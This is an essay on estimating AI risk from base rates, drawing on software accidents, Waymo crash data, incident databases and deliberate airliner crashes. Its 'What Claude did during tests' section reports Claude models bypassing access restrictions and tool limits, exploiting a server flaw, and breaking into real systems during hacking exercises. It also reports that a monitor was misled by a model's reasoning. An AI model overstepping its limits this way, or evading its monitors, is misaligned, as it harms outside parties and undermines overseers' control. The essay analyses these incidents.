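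Identical copies can also cause a whole fleet to fail together. Suppose each of a thousand machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one machine is faulty, but practically no chance that all of them are. If all the machines run the same program, there is a 99.9% chance that none is faulty and a 0.1% chance that they all are. The expected number of faulty machines is one in both cases.

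A program can do harm even while running exactly as its designers specified. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from errors in a program's requirements, such as an omission or a situation nobody planned for, rather than errors in its code. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers should assume that the software has faults and add constraints that hold whatever the software does, such as a circuit that blocks a radiation beam when the machine's settings don't match.

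### Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent a dangerous beam. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on software that one programmer had written over several years, partly from the code of earlier machines.

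In 1983 AECL used a fault tree to analyse the safety of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any remaining errors from the analysis. They also noted that software does not wear out. Leveson and Turner report that the analysts put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

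On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected the mistake. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change made in that time. The software kept the beam settings for X-rays, which need a much stronger beam, but moved the equipment in the beam's path to the position for electrons. It apparently had no check for this mismatch.

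The operator made a typing mistake and corrected it before starting the treatment. The console then displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received too little radiation. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

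The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. Experience usually makes a technology safer, but here it made an accident more likely, because the operator had become a faster typist and only fast editing triggered the fault.

The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault blew fuses and hurt nobody. The circuits worked because they were hardware and did not depend on the faulty program. This is strong evidence for Leveson's view that safety depends on the whole system.

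AECL's unrealistically low estimates of the accident rate also made accidents harder to recognise and helped keep one out of the count. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a switch and modified its machines. It told users that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns. The hospital staff considered her heating pad as a cause but ruled out an overdose because they believed AECL's figure. AECL also told them that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

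Only eleven Therac-25s were installed, and they gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Four of the six overdoses came after the supposed 100,000-fold improvement. Even if all eleven machines had run since the start of 1983, they would have accumulated about 45 machine-years by then, which works out to one overdose per seven or eight machine-years. The true rate was probably higher, since some machines started later and other overdoses may have gone unnoticed. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so much about how AECL developed the software remains unknown.

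### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two navigation units with nearly the same design and software as those of the Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the sensors before launch. On the Ariane 4, it kept running for a while after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. The Ariane 5 did not need it, but the designers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

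According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the alignment software exceeded 32,767, the largest value its 16 bits could hold. The navigation unit then reported a failure and shut down, as its specification required after any software error.

The backup unit had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, its boosters began to tear away, and it destroyed itself.

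A backup protects against random breakdowns, but this was a common-cause failure. The rocket's normal trajectory triggered the error in both units, so more backups would not have helped. The board blamed a habit of preparing only for random hardware failures, which made the computers switch off two healthy units.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed the values would stay small enough. Nobody seems to have checked that belief against the Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the navigation unit's specification. The original test plan called for simulations of the whole flight with the real navigation units, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that managers had dropped the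 units from those simulations in 1992. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

The Ariane 4's record was real evidence that the software worked, but only on the Ariane 4's trajectory.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges, still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function relied on a counter to stop trading once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked.

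In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for the old function. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated the old function, which could no longer detect when to stop.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. That is about 19,000 trades per order. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. (Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.)

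At first, the copies of the software on Knight's eight servers differed. Seven servers worked correctly but had no way to stop the eighth. While the market was open, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which restored the old function on all of them and made the losses worse.

Knight had several chances to stop the error sooner. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. An automatic cut-off would have stopped the trading even though nobody had foreseen the fault.

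Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders, and ten months later it lost about 60 times as much.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, although it had not told them that MCAS existed.

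On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, had pushed the nose down more than two dozen times while the pilots struggled for control, according to ABC News' *Key events in the troubled history of the Boeing 737 Max*. Boeing and the FAA then warned pilots about the danger, but the model stayed in service. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days.

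The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, also blames management failures, pressure to keep up production and weak oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification followed the rules. If so, an aircraft could meet every requirement and still have a fatal flaw, which could lead to the kind of accident Leveson warns about. But the committee also found that MCAS failed to meet Boeing's own design requirements, so inadequate requirements were not the only problem.

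The accident rate before the grounding depends on the number of flights, which sources disagree about. The Seattle television station KING 5 reported 650,000. The rate in AirlineRatings' *How safe is the Boeing 737?* implies only 277,000. Boeing's rate implies about 532,000 by the end of 2021, which includes a year of flying after the aircraft returned to service. The last column compares each resulting accident rate with the previous 737 generation's rate of 0.09 fatal crashes per million departures.

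| Source | Flights before the grounding | Fatal crashes per million flights | Compared with the previous 737 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING 5 | 650,000 | 3.1 | 34 times |
| Boeing | fewer than 532,000 | more than 3.8 | more than 42 times |
| AirlineRatings | 277,000 | 7.2 | 80 times |

The Airbus A320neo, the MAX's direct competitor, had made more than a million flights by the end of 2021 without a fatal crash. The early jet models that have since left service had about 3 fatal crashes per million departures. One new feature gave the MAX a rate at least that high before it was grounded.

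Two crashes in 650,000 flights are too few for a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 11 per million flights. But the lower end is four times the previous 737's rate, and an aircraft with that older rate would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of two or more fatal crashes in that many flights. The MAX, like Concorde, became an example because it crashed, but the case against the MAX is much stronger than the case against Concorde because both MAX crashes involved the same fault.

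The size of the increase also depends on what the MAX is compared with. Todd Curtis, who tracks aircraft accidents, calculated that its crash rate was about 14 times that of all 737s ever built, according to The Gazette. An article from INFORMS (2019), an association of operations researchers, put a MAX passenger's risk of death at about 1 in 300,000 per flight, more than 25 times the world average for 2008–2017.

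The two MAX crashes were only 2 of the 31 fatal accidents that Boeing counts for 2016–2025, but they caused 31% of the deaths on board. The MAX's flights before the grounding were only about 0.2% of all departures in that decade.

*Airbus A32x vs Boeing 737 Safety Occurrences* (Wild, 2024) reports a similar effect for 2008 to 2019. Boeing 737 accidents killed 18% more people than expected from the number of accidents. Wild attributes the excess to the two MAX crashes, and removing their 346 deaths reduces it to about 3%. But Wild's statistical test treats every death as a separate event, so it greatly overstates the evidence from the two crashes.

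Judging by Boeing's latest figures, the MAX has made about 7 million flights since returning to service without another fatal crash. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of roughly 0.4 fatal crashes per million flights for this period. The aircraft's lifetime average of 0.27 greatly understates the rate before the grounding and may overstate the rate since.

### Wrong requirements and missing limits

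For each case, the table gives the main mistaken assumption, what happened to any duplicate equipment, and a safeguard that could have prevented most of the harm.

| Case | Mistaken assumption | Duplicate equipment | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Testing had removed the dangerous faults | AECL had left out most of the hardware backups | The Therac-20's protective circuits |
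| Ariane 5 | A number would stay as small as on the Ariane 4 | The backup failed first | Keep sending the best available estimate after an error |
| Knight Capital | All eight servers had the new code | Seven good servers could not stop the eighth | An automatic limit on losses |
| 737 MAX | Pilots would respond in time | MCAS ignored the second sensor | Compare the two sensors |

None of these safeguards requires anyone to find the fault beforehand. Extra equipment helped only on the Therac-20, where it worked differently from the software. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software now often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may share faults with the system it is supposed to check.

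The cases support the broader claim about requirements less clearly. Ariane 5 fits it well, because its specification left out the new trajectory and required a healthy unit to shut down. The Therac-25, however, had real coding errors, which Leveson and Turner call unusual. Knight's accident began with a technician's oversight, and a faulty sensor contributed to the Lion Air crash. Almost any accident can be attributed to a missing constraint once we know how it happened, so finding one in all four cases is weak support. Leveson and Turner give no count for their statement that most computer-related accidents come from bad requirements.

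### Why there is no general accident rate

We can't estimate how often control software fails from four famous accidents, because they are a selected sample. Software also prevents accidents. The Airbus A320's computers can override its pilots too, yet the original A320 family has had only 0.07 fatal crashes per million departures. An analyst who used the MAX's record before its grounding as the reference class would get a rate more than forty times higher.

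Calculating a fair rate would require a count of all software-related accidents, but accident statistics often don't identify them. Boeing's categories for fatal accidents include loss of control and component failure but not software. AECL first attributed one radiation overdose to a switch, and a hospital recorded another as "cause unknown". Many software accidents may therefore appear under other headings.

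The count would also need a suitable measure of exposure. Machine-years are reasonable for the Therac-25 and departures for the MAX, but neither measures how often the software ran under the conditions that trigger its faults. Knight's defective function did no harm for seven years because nobody used it. Those years would have lowered any accident rate per server-year without providing evidence that the function was safe.

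### How close these programs are to AI

Control software resembles AI more than dams or reactors do. Companies can copy an AI model to millions of users, and each copy has the same weaknesses. Like Knight's router, AI agents can act faster than people can work out what is wrong. They also take over decisions that people used to make, and their operators may understand them as poorly as the MAX's pilots understood MCAS.

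Identical copies also have an advantage, because one correction can repair them all. Ordinary software is fairly easy to investigate after an accident. The Ariane board found the faulty instruction, reproduced the error in a simulation and published its report within about six weeks of the explosion. The behavior of a large neural network usually doesn't come from one faulty instruction, so its developers may find it much harder to explain a failure or be sure they have corrected it.

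None of these four programs formed plans or had any model of the people who could stop it. MCAS was only responding to a false sensor reading when it seemed to fight the Lion Air pilots. Knight's router did not try to reach the market another way after the company disconnected it. Protective circuits, loss limits and sensor comparisons might also stop an AI system that malfunctions, but these accidents provide no evidence about how well such safeguards would work against one that was trying to avoid them.

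## Safety records of driverless cars and AI agents

MCAS and Knight's router followed fixed rules, whereas driverless cars choose a route and predict what other drivers will do. AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with little supervision, also plan their own steps. One company has published enough data to calculate a crash rate for its driverless cars, but nobody has a comparable rate for agents.

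### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

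| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones. The second figure is based on only three crashes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%.

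To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

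Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make the company look much worse than it is.

Waymo's injury rate is similar in every city, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's percentage reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) almost entirely because the human rate is higher in San Francisco.

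The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk or tired and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

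### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, studied about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo itself reports.

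Until 2025, driverless-car companies had to report even minor scrapes, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore kept only 22% of 736 crashes, those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The crashes they kept included 64 that involved Waymo cars operating without a driver. Some of the researchers' judgments are debatable, but they would have had to wrongly discard about 140 Waymo crashes for Waymo's crash rate to match that of human drivers.

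The two analyses differ most over Austin, where IIHS, with only a small sample, found 4% more crashes than human drivers have, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS counted milder crashes and covered earlier years than Waymo did, and Waymo's weighting by district may also account for some of the difference.

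IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because companies don't have to disclose their mileage and only Waymo does. Cruise vehicles had 50 crashes serious enough to report, and Zoox vehicles had 10. A company with a good record has more reason to publish it, so Waymo's rate may be a poor guide to the whole industry.

### Why deaths remain uncertain

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average, they would be expected to have 2.7 in the distance Waymo has covered. An equally dangerous fleet would have none about 7% of the time, so even with no fatal crashes, Waymo couldn't rule out the human rate at the usual 5% level. With one fatal crash, it would need about 474 million miles to rule out that rate. Waymo reports driving more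 than 4 million miles a week, so it should reach that distance around the middle of 2027.

The figures for serious injuries suggest that deaths are rarer too, but rare crashes that are usually fatal would barely affect those figures. Another limitation, raised by analysts, is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also pools the miles of all its software versions because each version alone has too few, so a new version's safety record includes miles that earlier versions drove.

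### Three cars in one work zone

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars had a series of incidents in November 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of them drove into a closed work zone on US Route 101 near San Francisco on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

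Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas, including Phoenix and Miami, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo had little choice if the fault was in software that all its cars share.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the DMV's description of them as recurrent seems more accurate. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May 2026, and its recall report in June described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. After it resumed the rides later in the year, its cars entered closed work zones again, so whatever it had corrected evidently didn't solve the problem.

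According to Waymo, the Route 101 event caused no injuries or collisions, so it would not add to the company's injury figures even if they covered freeways. As with the Ariane 4's software, a long good record in ordinary conditions was little evidence of how the system would perform in unusual ones.

### Incident counts without exposure

Language-model agents have no equivalent of miles driven. The public AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI, mostly from the press. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches news articles for such events. Both depend largely on what journalists report, and neither records how often people use the systems. A rise in either count could come from more dangerous AI, more use, or more interest from reporters.

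AI use has grown so much that the rate of incidents could have fallen even as their number rose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, which means it more than quadrupled. If incidents had tripled that year, incidents per dollar would still have fallen by more than a quarter. A simple count also gives the same weight to a wrong answer for one customer and a fault that affects a million.

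Mandatory reporting would make the counts more complete. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes rules modelled on those for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to set out its argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it.

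This would capture near misses, but the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would miss anything that happens during internal testing. It also wouldn't provide data on how much people use the models.

### Fewer incidents, larger losses

Trout and colleagues try to supply the missing exposure data by building indexes of advanced AI incidents and use, then dividing the first by the second. Incidents per unit of use appear to be falling, although both indexes have biases that the researchers discuss at length.

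A unit of AI use is much harder to define than a flight. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase each year. An agent that works alone for a day has far more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question. The trend could therefore look quite different depending on whether use is measured by customers, sessions or hours of work.

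The same study finds signs that the worst losses are growing. Its examples run from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Trout and colleagues think this is because agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. They may be right, but the largest loss also tends to grow simply because there are more incidents. If losses were as heavy-tailed as those from nuclear accidents, with a tail exponent of 0.7, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about seven times as large, even if the technology didn't change.

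Dependence on a few suppliers is a stronger reason to expect large losses. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many customers at once.

The study's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in its findings. A falling incident rate makes AI easier to insure, and growing losses make the insurance more attractive.

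Trout and colleagues doubt that conventional accident statistics will ever help much, because AI models change too quickly for past losses to predict future ones. They want insurers to use performance test results instead. That would be an improvement only if the tests predict what agents do in real use.

### What Claude did during tests

AI companies can see far more of their models' behavior than journalists can. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes things that the company's model, Claude, did on real websites and servers. They fall into four groups:

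- running commands on a server by exploiting a flaw in its software
- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
- getting access to restricted data
- getting around the limits of a tool it had been given for reading web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal in the cases it has found. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

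Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases. Its September 2026 assessment examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

One of these incidents happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet had found the other three. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, so the search could have missed cases that Claude is bad at recognising.

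The four incidents involved seven separate runs, and the first search had found six of them. The rates calculated from these numbers differ greatly depending on the measure of exposure.

| Exposure | How often Claude did serious harm |
|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| The 141,000 exercises in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated repeats of the worst incident, with the same model | about 80% |

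The model in the last row is Claude Mythos 5, and two newer models did serious harm in about 30% of the repeats. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulations apply to the real world. Still, the table suggests that the rate in the first row is low mostly because the models rarely met such a situation, so it is weak evidence of how they behave when they do. A forecaster would need to know how often similar situations will arise in ordinary use, which nobody has measured. Anthropic's tests before release did not indicate misbehavior this severe.

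### Malfunction or unwanted means

Unlike a stuck valve, an agent can look for another route when something blocks it. Waymo's cars in the work zone don't seem to have been doing this. They apparently failed to recognise that the road was closed, which looks like a malfunction. The car that tried to pass the police is harder to classify, because it may have treated them as an obstacle to get around or misread an unusual pattern of traffic. An invented refund policy is also a malfunction, because it doesn't help the chatbot achieve anything.

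Much of what Anthropic reported in October looks different. Claude met a restriction and found another way to continue its task, both when it got access to restricted data and when it got around the limits of its tool. The server commands are probably another example. The case of the sensitive form is less clear, because Claude may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

The break-ins combine both kinds of failure. People mistakenly connected the models to the internet, and one model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. But Claude Mythos 5 also explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and when one approach failed, it tried another. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked them, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

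Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight. The models were doing a task that people had given them, but in ways those people didn't want. This behavior is less alarming than that of a system with its own aim, but it still differs from the failure of a broken part in a way that matters when choosing a reference class.

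Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated and that nobody was being harmed.

Classifying such events takes a lot of work. In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. An incident database that relied on this account would have recorded them as malfunctions. Anthropic had changed its view by September, after rerunning parts of the episodes and examining the models' internal activity.

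## Deliberate acts in accident records

Aviation accident statistics usually leave out crashes that someone caused on purpose. Boeing excludes sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action, as well as injuries that people inflict on themselves or others. Airbus explicitly excludes suicide. Probabilistic safety assessments (PSAs) of reactors also usually cover only unintentional failures. A base rate taken from these sources is therefore an estimate of the risk of unintended harm.

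Excluding deliberate crashes is a choice, because ICAO's definition of an accident, which Boeing reprints, leaves out self-inflicted injuries but not the deliberate destruction of an aircraft. Manufacturers have a good reason to exclude these crashes, since they want to find faults in aircraft and in how airlines fly them. But passengers who want to know their chance of dying need figures that include them.

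Both manufacturers also leave out crashes of unknown cause, so a crash that looks deliberate enters their statistics only if investigators find another cause. Such cases can remain open for years. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023), an intersec article by the transport security researchers Brian Michael Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth, someone, often a government or a pilots' association, almost always disputes a finding of pilot suicide.

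Here, a *deliberate act* is harm that someone with access to the system causes on purpose, as when a pilot crashes an airliner. The term excludes hijackers and bombers, who have to get past security first and whose record is quite different.

### How often pilots crash on purpose

In the best-known estimate, Alpo Vuorio, a Finnish aviation doctor, and colleagues attributed 24 of 7,244 fatal aircraft accidents (0.33%) between 1993 and 2012 to pilot suicide. The figure covers only the United States, as Pasha and Stokes (2018) make clear in *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, but Smithsonian magazine's *Suicide by Airplane* reports it without mentioning this. Most of the aircraft were small. The United States had about 360 fatal accidents a year, while Boeing now counts about three a year for the world's jets, so the percentage describes private flying rather than airlines.

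It is probably also too low. Vuorio and colleagues call it a minimum, because suicide is hard to prove after a crash. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* (Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues, 2018) lists 14 American cases from 1996 to 2004, all in private aviation. The list omits EgyptAir 990, which crashed off the American coast in 1999 with 217 people on board, because it includes only crashes that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) formally attributed to suicide. The NTSB blamed the co-pilot's actions but did not determine his reason for them.

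Jenkins and Butterworth found that pilots deliberately crashed six airliners in more than a billion flights over 40 years. The table also includes two probable cases and uses exactly a billion flights as the denominator, so the true rates are slightly lower.

| Crashes included | Number | Deaths | One per |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original six, 1982–2015 | 6 | 572 | 167 million flights |
| With China Eastern 5735 (2022) | 7 | 704 | 143 million |
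| With Malaysia Airlines 370 (2014) as well | 8 | 943 | 125 million |

Malaysia Airlines 370 disappeared over the Indian Ocean with 239 people on board. Investigators concluded that someone had probably flown it there on purpose, but did not determine who or why. The last row matches Bloomberg figures that Insurance Journal published in 2022, so the two counts differ only over this flight.

Boeing's rate for the last decade is one fatal accident per 9 million departures, which makes accidents at least fourteen times as common as deliberate crashes. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and there were only six deliberate crashes. The first row's 95% confidence interval is one per 77 million flights to one per 455 million.

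### Their share of deaths

A pilot who wants to crash usually kills everyone on board. The deliberate crashes in the table killed an average of about 100 people, compared with 36 onboard deaths per fatal accident in Boeing's data for 2016–2025. Deliberate acts therefore account for a much larger share of deaths than of crashes.

Bloomberg found that deliberate crashes would be the second-largest category of airline deaths if the usual statistics included them. It compared 554 deaths in deliberate crashes since 2013 with 1,745 deaths from other causes on Western-built jets, which would put the deliberate share at 24%. But the periods don't match, because the 1,745 deaths cover 2012 to 2021 and 132 of the 554 deaths occurred in 2022. The first two rows below use matching years. The last two add deaths from crashes that Boeing leaves out to Boeing's count of deaths on board.

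| Period and assumption | Other deaths | Deliberate deaths | Deliberate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2021, with Malaysia Airlines 370 | 1,745 | 422 | 19% |
| 2012–2021, without it | 1,745 | 183 | 9% |
| 2016–2025, with China Eastern 5735 | 1,115 | 132 | 11% |
| 2016–2025, with Air India 171 also deliberate | 1,115 | 373 | 25% |

If Air India 171 turns out to be an accident, its 241 deaths on board will count as accidental and the deliberate share for 2016–2025 will fall to 9%. One investigation could therefore change the share almost threefold. These figures exclude airliners that armed forces shot down, such as the Ukrainian jet that Iran destroyed in 2020 with 176 people on board.

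### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit shortly after 9:30. Twenty-six seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. These times are from the official report, as given by Code7700, a website for pilots.

The French accident investigation authority, BEA, found that the co-pilot had waited until he was alone in the cockpit. He had practised the same settings on the previous flight, when they had no effect because the aircraft was already descending. He kept the door locked and did not answer the captain, the air traffic controllers or the military. BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) records five violent blows on the door, the first about a minute and a half before the crash. The aircraft hit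 a mountain about ten minutes after the descent began and 25 seconds after ground warnings sounded.

Airlines installed reinforced cockpit doors with elaborate locks to keep hijackers out. In 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 used one to lock out the captain, then crashed the plane in the French Alps. The captain of a Mozambican airliner had done the same to his co-pilot in 2013 and crashed the plane in Namibia. The two crashes killed 183 people. The four hijackings of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000, so the doors may well have prevented more deaths than they enabled. French investigators recommended keeping the design because they feared that changing it would weaken security.

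Other safeguards failed because they depended on a pilot who wanted to land safely. Terrain warnings help only pilots who don't know they are about to hit the ground, and this co-pilot already knew. Medical certification relied largely on pilots to report their own illnesses. A psychiatrist had prescribed the co-pilot antidepressants, but BEA found that neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the authorities, and that he did not give the airline all his sick notes.

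A pilot who waits until he is alone, locks the cockpit door and ignores every call can defeat several safeguards at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates would badly understate the risk. The risk then depends mainly on how often a pilot wants to crash the plane. Intent works like a common-cause failure, except that the person can also adapt to new safeguards.

After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two people always stay in the cockpit. Germany dropped its rule two years later. The measure would have made the crash harder to carry out, but in earlier cases a second person in the cockpit did not prevent one. On EgyptAir 990, the captain came back and tried to pull the aircraft up, but the co-pilot shut off the engines.

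### China Eastern 5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China has not published a final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which helped recover data from the flight recorder, released its findings on 1 May 2026 in response to a freedom of information request. According to Insurance Journal, they show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position during cruise and the engines then slowed.

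The data also show the control wheels turning to roll the aircraft at least one full circle, and moving back and forth during the roll. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* reports that Jeff Guzzetti, a former American accident investigator, considers the dive intentional and interprets the back-and-forth movement as a struggle between two people. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, agrees that the commands came from the cockpit but does not find the evidence for a struggle conclusive.

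Three pilots were reportedly in the cockpit, so a rule requiring two people there would not have helped. Shutting down the engines cut power to the flight recorder, which stopped at about 26,000 feet. The NTSB did not release the voice recording, which might show who moved the switches. A deliberate act is now a much more likely explanation than it was in 2022, when the claim rested on anonymous sources, but no official investigation has confirmed it.

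### Air India 171

Fuel switches are also central to the crash of Air India 171, a Boeing 787, just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The preliminary report found that both switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" about three seconds after lift-off, but did not explain how or why.

The evidence since then is mixed. The Indian government said in July 2026 that investigators had found nothing wrong with the switches' locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). They were still examining the module that contains the switches. Bloomberg had reported in May that investigators increasingly suspected deliberate action by a pilot. The Federation of Indian Pilots disputes this. Chitra's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* describes simulator tests that the federation thinks show that the switches stayed in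 "run" for the first seconds and that an electrical or system fault may have shut down the engines. The federation has a stake in the answer because it represents pilots, but its explanation deserves a proper test.

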